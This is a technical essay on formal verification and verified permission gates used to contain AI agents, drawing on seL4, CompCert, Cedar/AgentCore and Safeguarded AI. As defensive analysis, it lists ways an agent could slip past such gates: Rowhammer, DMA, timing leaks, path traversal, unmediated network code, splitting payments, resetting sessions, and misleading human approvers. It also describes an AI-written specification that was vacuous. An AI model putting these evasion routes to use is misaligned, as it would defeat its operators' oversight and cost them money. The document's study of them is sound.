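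Another 1,200 lines start the kernel. An error there could give the agent write access to the gate's memory from the beginning, and the proved code would then enforce the wrong permissions. seL4's developers have reviewed the assembly and start-up code thoroughly by hand. They also proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct, down to the level of a precise executable specification. Other research groups have verified assembly code, but combining all these results in one proof is still a research problem.

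The proof also assumes that the assembly code correctly manages the processor's translation lookaside buffer and caches. The buffer stores recent address translations to save time. When the kernel takes a page of memory from the agent and gives it to the gate, it must also delete the old translation, or the agent can keep writing to that page. Caches, which hold copies of recently used data, need similar care.

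The kernel also uses address translation for its own memory. The developers worked out by hand the conditions the kernel must meet for that memory to behave normally, then proved that it meets them. Isabelle can check that proof, but it can't check whether the list of conditions is complete.

Many devices can write to memory without going through the processor (direct memory access). A network card stores incoming data at the address its driver sets. If a faulty or hostile driver gives it the address of the gate's state, the next message from the network can change "halted" to "normal". A designer can leave such devices out or verify their drivers. Many computers also have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the addresses each device can reach. With an IOMMU, the company has to trust the IOMMU and its settings instead of every driver.

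seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. Suppose a gate compares an eight-character approval code with the right one and stops at the first wrong character. A guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to fail, so an agent that can measure the difference needs at most 8 × 95 = 760 guesses instead of 95^8, or about 7 quadrillion. The gate's programmer can fix this by always comparing all eight characters. It is harder to stop programs from affecting each other's speed through a shared cache, and researchers are still working on that for seL4.

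Finally, the processor has to behave as its manual describes. Formal descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets now exist, and seL4's translation validation uses them. But nobody has shown that the chips on sale match these descriptions.

### Flipped bits

Radiation, wear or deliberate interference can change a stored bit. The example gate stores its state in two bits, and the table shows what happens if one of them flips.

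| State before | First bit flips | Second bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (00) | halted (10) | restricted (01) |
| Restricted (01) | unused (11) | normal (00) |
| Halted (10) | normal (00) | unused (11) |

The gate treats the unused value as halted, so the two faults that produce it do no harm beyond the interruption. But a fault can also change a restricted or halted gate to normal, and the rule for the unused value can't prevent that.

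A full byte allows a safer code. The gate could store 11111000 for normal, 00011111 for restricted and 00000000 for halted, and treat the other 253 values as halted too. At least five bits would have to flip to release a halted gate, and six to turn a restricted gate into a normal one. The drawback is that any single flipped bit halts a working gate. Testing every request with all 256 values takes about 67 million tests, which would run in less than a tenth of a second at a billion tests a second.

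The compiler can undo this protection. If it has access to every place where the program writes the state, it may infer that only three values ever occur. The leftmost bit is 1 only in the code for normal, so the compiler could save time by testing that bit alone. One flipped bit could then release a halted gate. CompCert's theorem would allow this change, because the program behaves the same as long as the memory works. The programmer can prevent this by declaring the variable "volatile", which tells the compiler that the variable's value may change at any time. The company should then run the 67 million tests on the compiled program.

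Bits can also flip in places this code doesn't protect, such as the approval field or the gate's answer. The payment service can guard against a damaged answer by accepting only one particular 32-bit number as permission.

An agent may be able to cause such faults on purpose. In some memory chips, repeatedly accessing the same rows can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an attack known as Rowhammer. The agent uses only memory it is allowed to use, so seL4's integrity theorem doesn't prevent the attack, but running the gate on a separate machine does.

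### Defective processors and redundancy

Some processors occasionally give a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis by Meta that found the problem in about one of every 1,000 machines. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that defective processors gave a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every 51 days. For defective AI accelerators, it was one every 45 days.

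The combined figures for machines and processors imply that an average machine produces about 8 × 10^-7 wrong outputs per hour, some 800 times civil aviation's target for catastrophic failures. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different studies and most wrong outputs would not change a gate's decision. But it suggests that for a fully tested gate on an ordinary server, the processor is more likely to cause an error than the program.

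Defective chips tend to make errors repeatedly, so the company could find some of them by rerunning the gate's full test on the installed machine every night. The test could still miss a defect that appears only at certain temperatures.

Redundancy gives better protection. Two machines can run the gate, with the payment service paying only if both permit the request. If one machine in 1,000 is defective and defects are independent, both machines will be defective in only one pair in a million. Defects may not be independent if the chips share a design flaw or come from the same bad batch. Redundancy also doesn't help if both machines receive the same damaged request, or if the device that compares their answers fails.

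A single processor can also check its own arithmetic by storing every number multiplied by a constant, such as 97. The sum of two such numbers is also a multiple of 97, so any other result reveals an error. A random error has about a one in 97 chance of going unnoticed, and a larger multiplier reduces this chance. Memory chips use a different code, with extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) concludes that such codes and repeated calculation reduce silent errors but do not eliminate them, and often slow the system considerably.

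### Searching for bugs in verified software

Researchers have also looked for bugs in software that comes with a proof. Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct result under the C standard and prints a number calculated from its final variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the printed numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

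"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used compilers. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Even with optimisation switched off, a common precaution, testing found two bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM that produced wrong code.

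In CompCert, six of the bugs that produced wrong code were in the unproved front end. Another two came from its formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the faulty instructions. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to part of the front end. The researchers tested the newer version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. All the other compilers faced the same kind of test and had bugs in their optimisation stages, a part of the compiler that CompCert's proof covers. The test programs, which Csmith generated, contained no floating-point calculations or text, so the result doesn't extend to them.

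In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They read the code, disturbed the network and file systems during tests, and checked whether a bug in one system also existed in the others. In more than eight months of searching, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Similar systems without proofs have many protocol bugs.

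Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects each system to the network and the disk. For example, a user of one system could put a line break and a second command into the name of a data item, and the server would carry out that command too. Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool accept incorrect programs. The last two were in the specifications. The unproved parts with the bugs were usually only a few hundred lines long, so a team could test them heavily. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The code that reads requests for the example gate is this kind of connecting layer, which is a good reason to prove it as well.

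In April 2026 the blogger kirancodes tested lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains that kirancodes deleted the theorems and documentation so that the AI model Claude wouldn't know about the proof and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzing programs for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million tests, and found no memory errors in the proved code.

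Claude did find a memory error in the Lean runtime, the buffer overflow mentioned in the previous section. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program can write far beyond the reserved space. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger this. Claude also found that the part of the program that opens archive files, which had no proof, used the size stated in a file without checking it. A small file with a stated size of exabytes made it run out of memory and crash.

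The table shows where the faults lay in all three investigations. For CompCert, it counts only the bugs that led to wrong code.

| Software | Proved code | Specification or model | Verification tools | Unproved surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Three distributed systems | 0 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 4 | 3 | 19 |

The sample is small, and someone may yet find a bug in the proved code, but these investigators searched hard for one without success.

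### The record in use

seL4 has protected experimental drones for years. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited visitors to "steal this drone", and nobody managed to compromise the system. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in mass-produced electric cars since 2024, starting with the ONVO L60.

An older example is line 14 of the Paris Métro, which has run without drivers since October 1998. Engineers at Matra Transport wrote its safety-critical software with the B method. They started from an abstract specification and added detail in steps, proving at each step that the new version refined the previous one. A tool then translated the result into about 86,000 lines of Ada code. The trains' computers also check their own arithmetic with a more elaborate form of the multiplication code described above. In 2007 ClearSy, a company that develops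 tools for the B method, reported that nobody had found a bug in the proved software since the proofs, in testing or in service.

These records are encouraging but limited. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that nine years without a failure, with no other evidence, give only a 50% chance of nine more. Trains also do much the same thing every day, so rare combinations of events may never have occurred. The drone challenge is better evidence about resistance to attackers, but it lasted only as long as the conference. Military systems also use seL4, but their operators may be reluctant to publish faults. A clean record also can't show how much of the success came from the proof, since the engineers on line 14 also tested their software and guarded against hardware errors.

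seL4's developers still test their kernel. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked one of them, Gerwin Klein, what there was left to test. Klein's list includes the code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations without a proof, speed, and whether the kernel's interface does what people intended.

### Two philosophical objections

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that proof can't guarantee how a program will perform, even in theory. An algorithm is an abstract object, like a triangle in geometry, so we can prove theorems about it. A program running on a computer is a physical process, which we can learn about only from experience. The flipped bits illustrate his point, because the proof that a halted gate stays halted assumes that the gate's memory never changes by itself.

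In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had made such a claim. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) quotes Hoare as writing that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text alone. Fetzer was right to reject this, because cosmic rays can change what the gate does when it runs, and its text contains nothing about them.

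Fetzer's objection applies to all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model and needs separate evidence that the bridge resembles it. Barwise thinks computers are unusually well suited to this approach because people built them and understand them well. Paulson adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. The objection also applies to testing, since even a full test shows only what one machine did on one day, and we still have to infer that it will do the same tomorrow.

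De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had raised a more practical objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, use the result and find mistakes. They argued that nobody would do this for a program's proof, because it is long and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code, gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED", and still doesn't know what will happen when the program reaches its limits.

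They also believed that nobody could verify a system large enough to do a real-world task. CompCert and seL4 have since refuted this, and *QED at Large* (2020) uses CompCert as its example. Nobody has to read 20,000 lines of proof either, because a small program can check them. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied to the article in 1979, later wrote in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* that the article had attacked a view held only by the most naive supporters of verification, though he conceded that there were quite a few of them.

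Part of the objection still holds. A program can check the proof, but people have to read the specification and the assumptions, and confidence in those does come from colleagues finding mistakes. De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who think a system can't fail leave out the protection that would limit the damage if it did. This could happen with the example gate. A proof shows that a working gate never stores the unused value, so a programmer might delete the rule for that value as dead code. A flipped bit could then do more harm.

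### After a change

Changes to seL4 have mostly been easier to verify than the original kernel, though De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to expect this of changed programs. Verifying a typical optimisation took days, compared with years for the first proof, but one new feature was much harder. The work a change causes depends on which assumptions and proofs it affects. The table gives examples for the gate.

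| Change | What stays valid | What the company must redo |
|---|---|---|
| The limit rises from 100 to 200 | the proofs about seL4 | the table, the gate's proof, the check of the compiled code |
| A new version of GCC | the proofs about the C code | translation validation and the full test, for the gate and the kernel |
| A different type of processor | the proof about the gate's C code, if number formats stay the same | everything about the compiled code and timing, and the choice of a verified seL4 configuration |
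| A new network card | every theorem | the check that the card can't reach the gate's memory |

A change of compiler is easy to overlook. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool for checking automatically generated C programs that monitor other systems. The tool relies on the Clang compiler to translate the C code into the form it checks. Users who later compile the same code with a different version or settings have to make sure for themselves that its behaviour stays the same.

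Proofs about machine instructions, like those Claude wrote for 123 libraries, don't depend on a compiler, but each applies to only one compiled program. Even a harmless change to the source can move instructions to new addresses, and someone then has to repair or regenerate the proof. AI has greatly reduced the work this takes.

Proofs can also become outdated even if the software hasn't changed. seL4's original timing analysis was for older Arm processors. When Arm stopped publishing how long each instruction takes, the developers couldn't repeat the analysis for newer models. They have recently redone it for 64-bit RISC-V processors whose designs are public.

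The gate is small enough that the company can automate most of this work. Whenever someone changes the code or the compiler, a script can run the solver, the translation check and the 67 million tests before anyone installs the new version. But plugging in a network card doesn't start the script, so someone also has to keep a list of the proof's assumptions and check them whenever the hardware changes.

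## Placing a verified kernel in front of an AI agent

A full test or proof of the example gate covers every request in every state, so the result doesn't depend on who sends the requests. This is useful when the sender is an AI agent, because nobody can list in advance what a large language model will ask for. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent framework, the software that carries out a language model's decisions by reading files and calling tools.

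### An AI that may request anything

Verification tools represent an unpredictable component with a technique called havoc. An engineer declares a procedure and its return type but leaves out its body. The verifier must then assume that the procedure can return any value of that type at any time. Moon and Varshney model the AI this way, as a procedure that returns an action.

In the example gate, the agent chooses the class, the tier and the amount, while the approval and the alarm come from elsewhere. The agent's three fields take 16 bits, so the verifier treats any agent, however capable, as picking one of 65,536 values at each step. The company can therefore switch to a stronger model without redoing the proof.

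Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which an agent works through a graph of steps. Their version gives the AI four kinds of action. The policy has three rules: the agent may read files only inside one workspace folder, it may call only tools on an approved list, and it must stop after a set number of steps.

### The theorem

Let s be the framework's state, a the action the AI chooses, e the resulting event and s′ the next state. An event is something that happens outside the framework, such as a file being read. A refusal counts as an event with no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step. For the example gate, it might be "If e is a payment, then the gate was not halted in s and a person had approved a." Since Π refers to the event itself, a gate that records a refusal but sends the payment anyway violates the policy.

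Like seL4's proof, the theorem links two descriptions of the system, an abstract model M and a more detailed model I. It has two conditions:

- In M, every step satisfies the policy Π_M, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
- I refines M. Their starting states correspond, and every step of I has a corresponding step of M with the same action. If the step of M satisfies Π_M, the step of I satisfies the detailed policy Π_I.

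The conclusion is that for every AI and every step i of every run,

Π_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_(i+1)).

This follows because refinement gives every run of I a corresponding run of M with the same actions. By the first condition, each step of that run satisfies Π_M, so each step of I satisfies Π_I. The AI may base each choice on everything that has happened so far, but its choices in one run form a single sequence, and the first condition covers all sequences. Rushby's formula for safety kernels relies on the same reasoning.

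### Checks against empty specifications

Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, produced the specification, the detailed model and the proof in Dafny. As the earlier experiments with Dafny showed, AI-written code can pass verification without having a useful specification. Moon and Varshney took two precautions against this. The AI that wrote the safety property saw a description of the interface and a template, but not the framework's code, so it couldn't simply restate what the code does. Each specification also had to pass three checks:

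1. Dafny accepts its syntax and types within 30 seconds.
2. The proof fails if someone removes its arguments and nearly all of its invariant. If such an empty proof succeeded, the theorem would demand almost nothing.
3. The proof fails if an AI inserts a plausible mistake into it.

The researchers tested two agents, one that reads files and one that answers questions by looking up documents. They ran the process twice on each agent, once with the code hidden from the AI that wrote the property and once with it visible. All four runs passed every check, and Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph.

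Even so, one of the four policies put no limit on documents when the AI could see the second agent's code. The template had a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools, but nothing for documents. When the AI couldn't see the code, it treated each document as a tool, so the proof showed that the agent reads only approved documents. When it could see the code, it recognised that documents are not tools and left the list of tool calls permanently empty. The specification required every tool call to be on the approved list, which is always true of an empty list.

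The checks missed the problem because they put mistakes only into the proof. Breaking the agent, as the company did with copies of the example gate, would probably have exposed it, because the theorem would still hold for an agent that reads any document. Moon and Varshney suggest checking that each list in the policy can contain something.

### What the guarantee rests on

The trusted base includes the policy, the correspondence between the models and reality, Dafny and its compiler, and the code that turns the AI's raw text into a typed action, but not the AI model, its training or its instructions. The theorem is about a state machine. Dafny translates the verified version into Python, and when the researchers tested the running program with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

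The policy needs careful reading too. In the published excerpts, the file rule requires a path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If the program compares paths as plain text and the workspace is "/work", then "/work/../payroll" passes, even though ".." means "go up one folder" and the path leads to the payroll. Unless other code simplifies paths first, this is a specification error, and the proof can't reveal it.

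The guarantee is also weaker when the approved actions are broad. If the approved tools include one that can run any command, the theorem still holds, but it guarantees little more than that the agent used an approved tool.

Finally, every outside effect must pass through the modelled interface. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity, which amounts to Anderson's complete mediation for AI agents. If the framework also lets the agent run Python code with network access, the agent can contact the payment service without producing a typed action. The theorem remains true, because it covers only modelled events, but it no longer protects the company's money.

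The company has to rule out such routes separately. For the example gate, it could have the payment service accept only instructions signed with a key that the gate alone holds. Reaching the service through another network connection would then not help the agent. The company would also have to look for other ways to pay, such as an old payment system or a bank's website with a stored password. Operating-system isolation can keep the key away from the agent, but ordinary sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, are not formally verified. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux kernel flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that had existed for nearly a decade and let ordinary programs gain extra privileges.

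### Cedar

Companies already use a decision component with proofs behind it. Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon for writing rules about who may do what. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. The example gate's permission rule would look like this:

```
permit (principal, action, resource)
when {
    (context.state == "normal" ||
     (context.state == "restricted" && context.amount <= 100)) &&
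    !context.alarm &&
    (context.approved ||
     (context.actionClass < 12 && context.tier < 3))
};
```

Cedar doesn't keep state between requests, so another program must store the gate's state, update it after each request and pass it to Cedar. If that program fails to record a halt, Cedar will permit requests that should be refused according to the table.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon's engineers verified the Cedar language. They wrote a readable 1,673-line model of Cedar in Lean and proved theorems about it. They proved, for example, that Cedar denies every request that matches a forbid rule or matches no permit rule, and that the order of the rules doesn't change its answer.

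Customers run a separate program of about 15,700 lines of Rust. The engineers did not prove that it matches the model. They use a test program that generates millions of random inputs every day and compares the Rust program's answers with the model's. For parts without a model, such as the parser that reads the rules, the test program checks properties directly. For example, it checks that writing a rule out as text and reading it back in gives the same rule.

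| Method | Bugs found | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 | validator |
| Comparison of the Rust program with the model | 10 | authorizer (6), validator (4) |
| Direct tests of properties | 11 | parser (6), formatter (2), validator (3) |

The authorizer makes the decisions, and the validator checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. Some of the bugs in the table were in the model. In one case, the model rejected a valid form of internet address that the Rust program accepted.

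Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs, and the engineers found it because Lean required a proof that the validator always finishes. Another was in the Rust code for "in", the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group, so an error there can give access to the wrong people. Testing every possible request would be impossible because Cedar's requests can contain text and lists of any length.

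In 2024 the engineers thought that tools for verifying Rust code were too limited for a program like Cedar. Amazon has since verified much of its isolation engine, which is also written in Rust, so a proof of Cedar's production code may now be feasible.

Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, which matters for safety kernels. An error in a permit rule can only lead to a refusal, but an error in a forbid rule can let a request through. Suppose a forbid rule blocks payments when "amount + fee" exceeds 1,000. If the sum is too large for Cedar's 64-bit numbers, the calculation fails, Cedar ignores the rule, and a broad permit rule may allow the payment. The validator catches misspelled fields and other type errors in advance, but it doesn't catch this overflow, which isn't a type error. It is safer to put limits in permit rules, as in the code above.

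Three faults that became public in 2026 were in software around Cedar's core. Two were in the package that lets Java programs use Cedar. NIST's *CVE-2026-55773 Detail* (2026) describes a failure to handle special characters safely when the package turned values into rule text. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes a confusion between types of data passing from Java to Rust. Newer versions fix both. The third fault was in a component for web servers. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) classifies it as an interpretation conflict, meaning that two programs read the same request differently, as with the payment request that had two amounts.

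### Tool calls in AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers a service called AgentCore for running AI agents. AgentCore's Gateway sits between an agent and its tools, uses Cedar to check each tool call, and refuses any call that no rule permits. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced on 3 March that these controls were available to all customers.

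The design follows the same reasoning as the 1972 reference monitor. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that developers must treat the language model as untrusted and put the controls outside it. The controls apply only to tool calls that go through the Gateway, so the customer has to make sure the agent has no other way to reach the tools.

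Administrators can describe a rule in English, and a language model translates it into Cedar. A solver then looks for rules that permit everything, permit nothing or conflict with each other. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs that five such analyses find a counterexample whenever one exists and report only real ones, provided the solver is correct. In a trial on eight sample applications, a demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three.

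The solver can also compare an old set of rules with a new one. In an example from AWS, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, except for limited-edition products. An administrator changes the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that it wouldn't have got under the old rule, even though the added condition looks stricter. The solver reports that the new rules are more permissive, and a person has to decide whether the company wants that. A rule can pass every automatic check even if the language model writes a limit of 1,000 when the administrator asked for 100.

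### Many small steps

The example gate's restricted limit of 100 applies to each request separately. Suppose class 5 covers transfers between the company's own accounts. The company can reverse these, so they need no approval. An agent that sends one request a second can then move 360,000 in an hour without contradicting the proof.

The 32-bit running total considered earlier would prevent this, but a full test would then take 52 days. A total that never exceeds a limit L needs only log₂(L + 1) bits, rounded up, which is 10 bits for a limit of 1,000. The table shows how long a full test would take for several limits, at a billion tests a second.

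| Limit | Extra bits | Cases | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 until a person resets the gate | 10 | 2^30 | 1 second |
| 1,000 a day | 10, plus 1 for a signal at midnight | 2^31 | 2 seconds |
| 1,000,000 until a person resets the gate | 20 | 2^40 | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 in any 24 consecutive clock hours | 240, plus 1 for an hourly signal | 2^261 | impossible |

The daily limit is easy to verify, but an agent can move 1,000 just before midnight and another 1,000 just after. The last version prevents this by storing a separate total for each of the past 24 hours. It has far too many states to test them all, but a solver could still prove it correct using the invariant that the 24 totals add up to at most 1,000. Both versions add a clock to the trusted base.

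The addition itself needs 11 bits, because in 10 bits the sum 1,000 + 100 wraps around to 76, which is under the limit.

AgentCore's customers can now write limits of this kind. In August 2026 Amazon released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that supports rules about earlier actions. According to InfoQ (2026), a separate program calculates the count or total from the recorded events and passes the result to Cedar. The Cedar theorems above don't cover that program.

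The rules can also be wrong. Suppose the limit is $5,000, and three transfers of $2,000 arrive at the same moment. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, the total is zero each time, and all three go through. The rule should count requests instead. This is the same kind of error as when the two processor cores each read a total of 900.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can look back at most 24 hours, and only within one session. The customer's software chooses the number that identifies the session. Each new session starts from zero, so a limit of $5,000 per session doesn't limit the account if the software can open new sessions.

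The same page has an example rule that permits a sale of shares if someone approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. As written, one approval to sell 100 shares would also cover every further sale of 100 in that hour. The example only illustrates the syntax, but a company that copied it would need another condition to limit each approval to one sale.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a more general limit, a budget that covers different kinds of action. In the sample implementation, creating something uses 10 units, running a program uses at least 25, and reading uses none. A temporary authorisation with a budget of 1,000 units therefore allows at most 40 program runs but any amount of reading. The paper only sketches its proofs and leaves machine-checked ones to future work.

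Reading can do harm in small steps too. An agent might read 1,000 individually harmless records that together reveal which customers are about to leave. A gate can limit how many records the agent reads, but it can forbid the harmful combination only if someone defines that combination in terms of fields the gate receives.

### What a correct gate cannot judge

A gate can check an email's recipient and length, but not whether the message is true. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method for this reason. They suggest combining it with statistical methods that estimate how often a model's text breaks a rule.

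Numbers from the agent have the same weakness. In AWS's discount rule, the size of the order comes from the language model's tool call. Cedar can check that the number is at least 50, but not that the customer ordered 50 items. To check that, the gate would have to read the number from the order database. AWS's rules for customer status similarly take the status from a login token that the model can't change.

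Human approval reaches the example gate as a single bit. If the agent describes a payment to a stranger as a customer refund and a manager believes it and approves, the bit is 1 and the gate permits the payment, as its specification requires. The company can reduce this risk by building the approval screen from the fields the gate will use, such as the recipient and the amount, instead of the agent's description. The gate should also accept the approval only for that exact request.

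Too many approval requests make this worse. AWS warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention. If a manager receives 200 requests a day and wrongly approves 1% of them, even a bug-free gate will permit two bad actions a day.

### A gatekeeper with a model of the world

A more ambitious proposal is to judge actions by their likely consequences. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a research programme for this at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only if a proof showed that the risk of harm was low enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes the wider approach, which has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof.

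For a power grid, AI systems would help engineers build a model of power stations, lines and demand, and define what counts as a blackout. Another AI would train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that

for every C in 𝓘, P(harm | C) ≤ p,

where 𝓘 is the set of plausible starting conditions and p is the highest acceptable probability of harm. People would have to check the model and the specification.

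The choice of p matters because small risks add up. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm and an agent takes 1,000 independent actions a day, the chance of harm is about 0.1% a day and 31% a year. A useful guarantee would have to cover the whole period of operation.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can build accurate enough models for the threats that matter most. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a program could deduce the effects of an action. Even with such rules, a prover would need detailed data on the starting conditions, which nobody could collect for something like a human body or a city. He also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon.

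A simple inequality shows how much depends on the model:

P(harm) ≤ P(the model is wrong) + P(harm, if the model is right).

A proof can reduce only the second term. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the argument can't show that the total risk is below 1%, however small p is.

A model can use cautious assumptions instead of accurate predictions. The analysis of ACAS X, for example, assumed only a minimum acceleration, so its proof covers every pilot who accelerates at least that much. The grid's engineers could likewise assume a range for demand instead of a forecast. But the wider the ranges, the fewer actions the gatekeeper can prove safe. For a question like whether a new molecule is harmless to people, a range wide enough to trust would probably make the gatekeeper reject almost everything.

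Another reply is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the updated plan from May 2026, includes monitors that compare observations with the model while the system runs, and backup controllers that can take over. This works if the mismatch appears before the harm and a safe backup exists. Both conditions may hold for a power grid, but probably neither holds for the release of an engineered microbe.

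The programme has changed direction since 2024, though mainly for other reasons. In a November interview, ARIA (2025) explained why it had dropped the programme's machine-learning strand. Dalrymple, who still led the programme then, expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of the required capabilities anyway. According to Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and will start with cybersecurity.

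Dickson's objection is weakest in cybersecurity, because the system being modeled is mostly software, which people wrote and can read in full. Even the example gate contains a small model of the world, the list of actions that count as irreversible, but a person can review that list row by row, which nobody can do with a model of an economy or an ecosystem.
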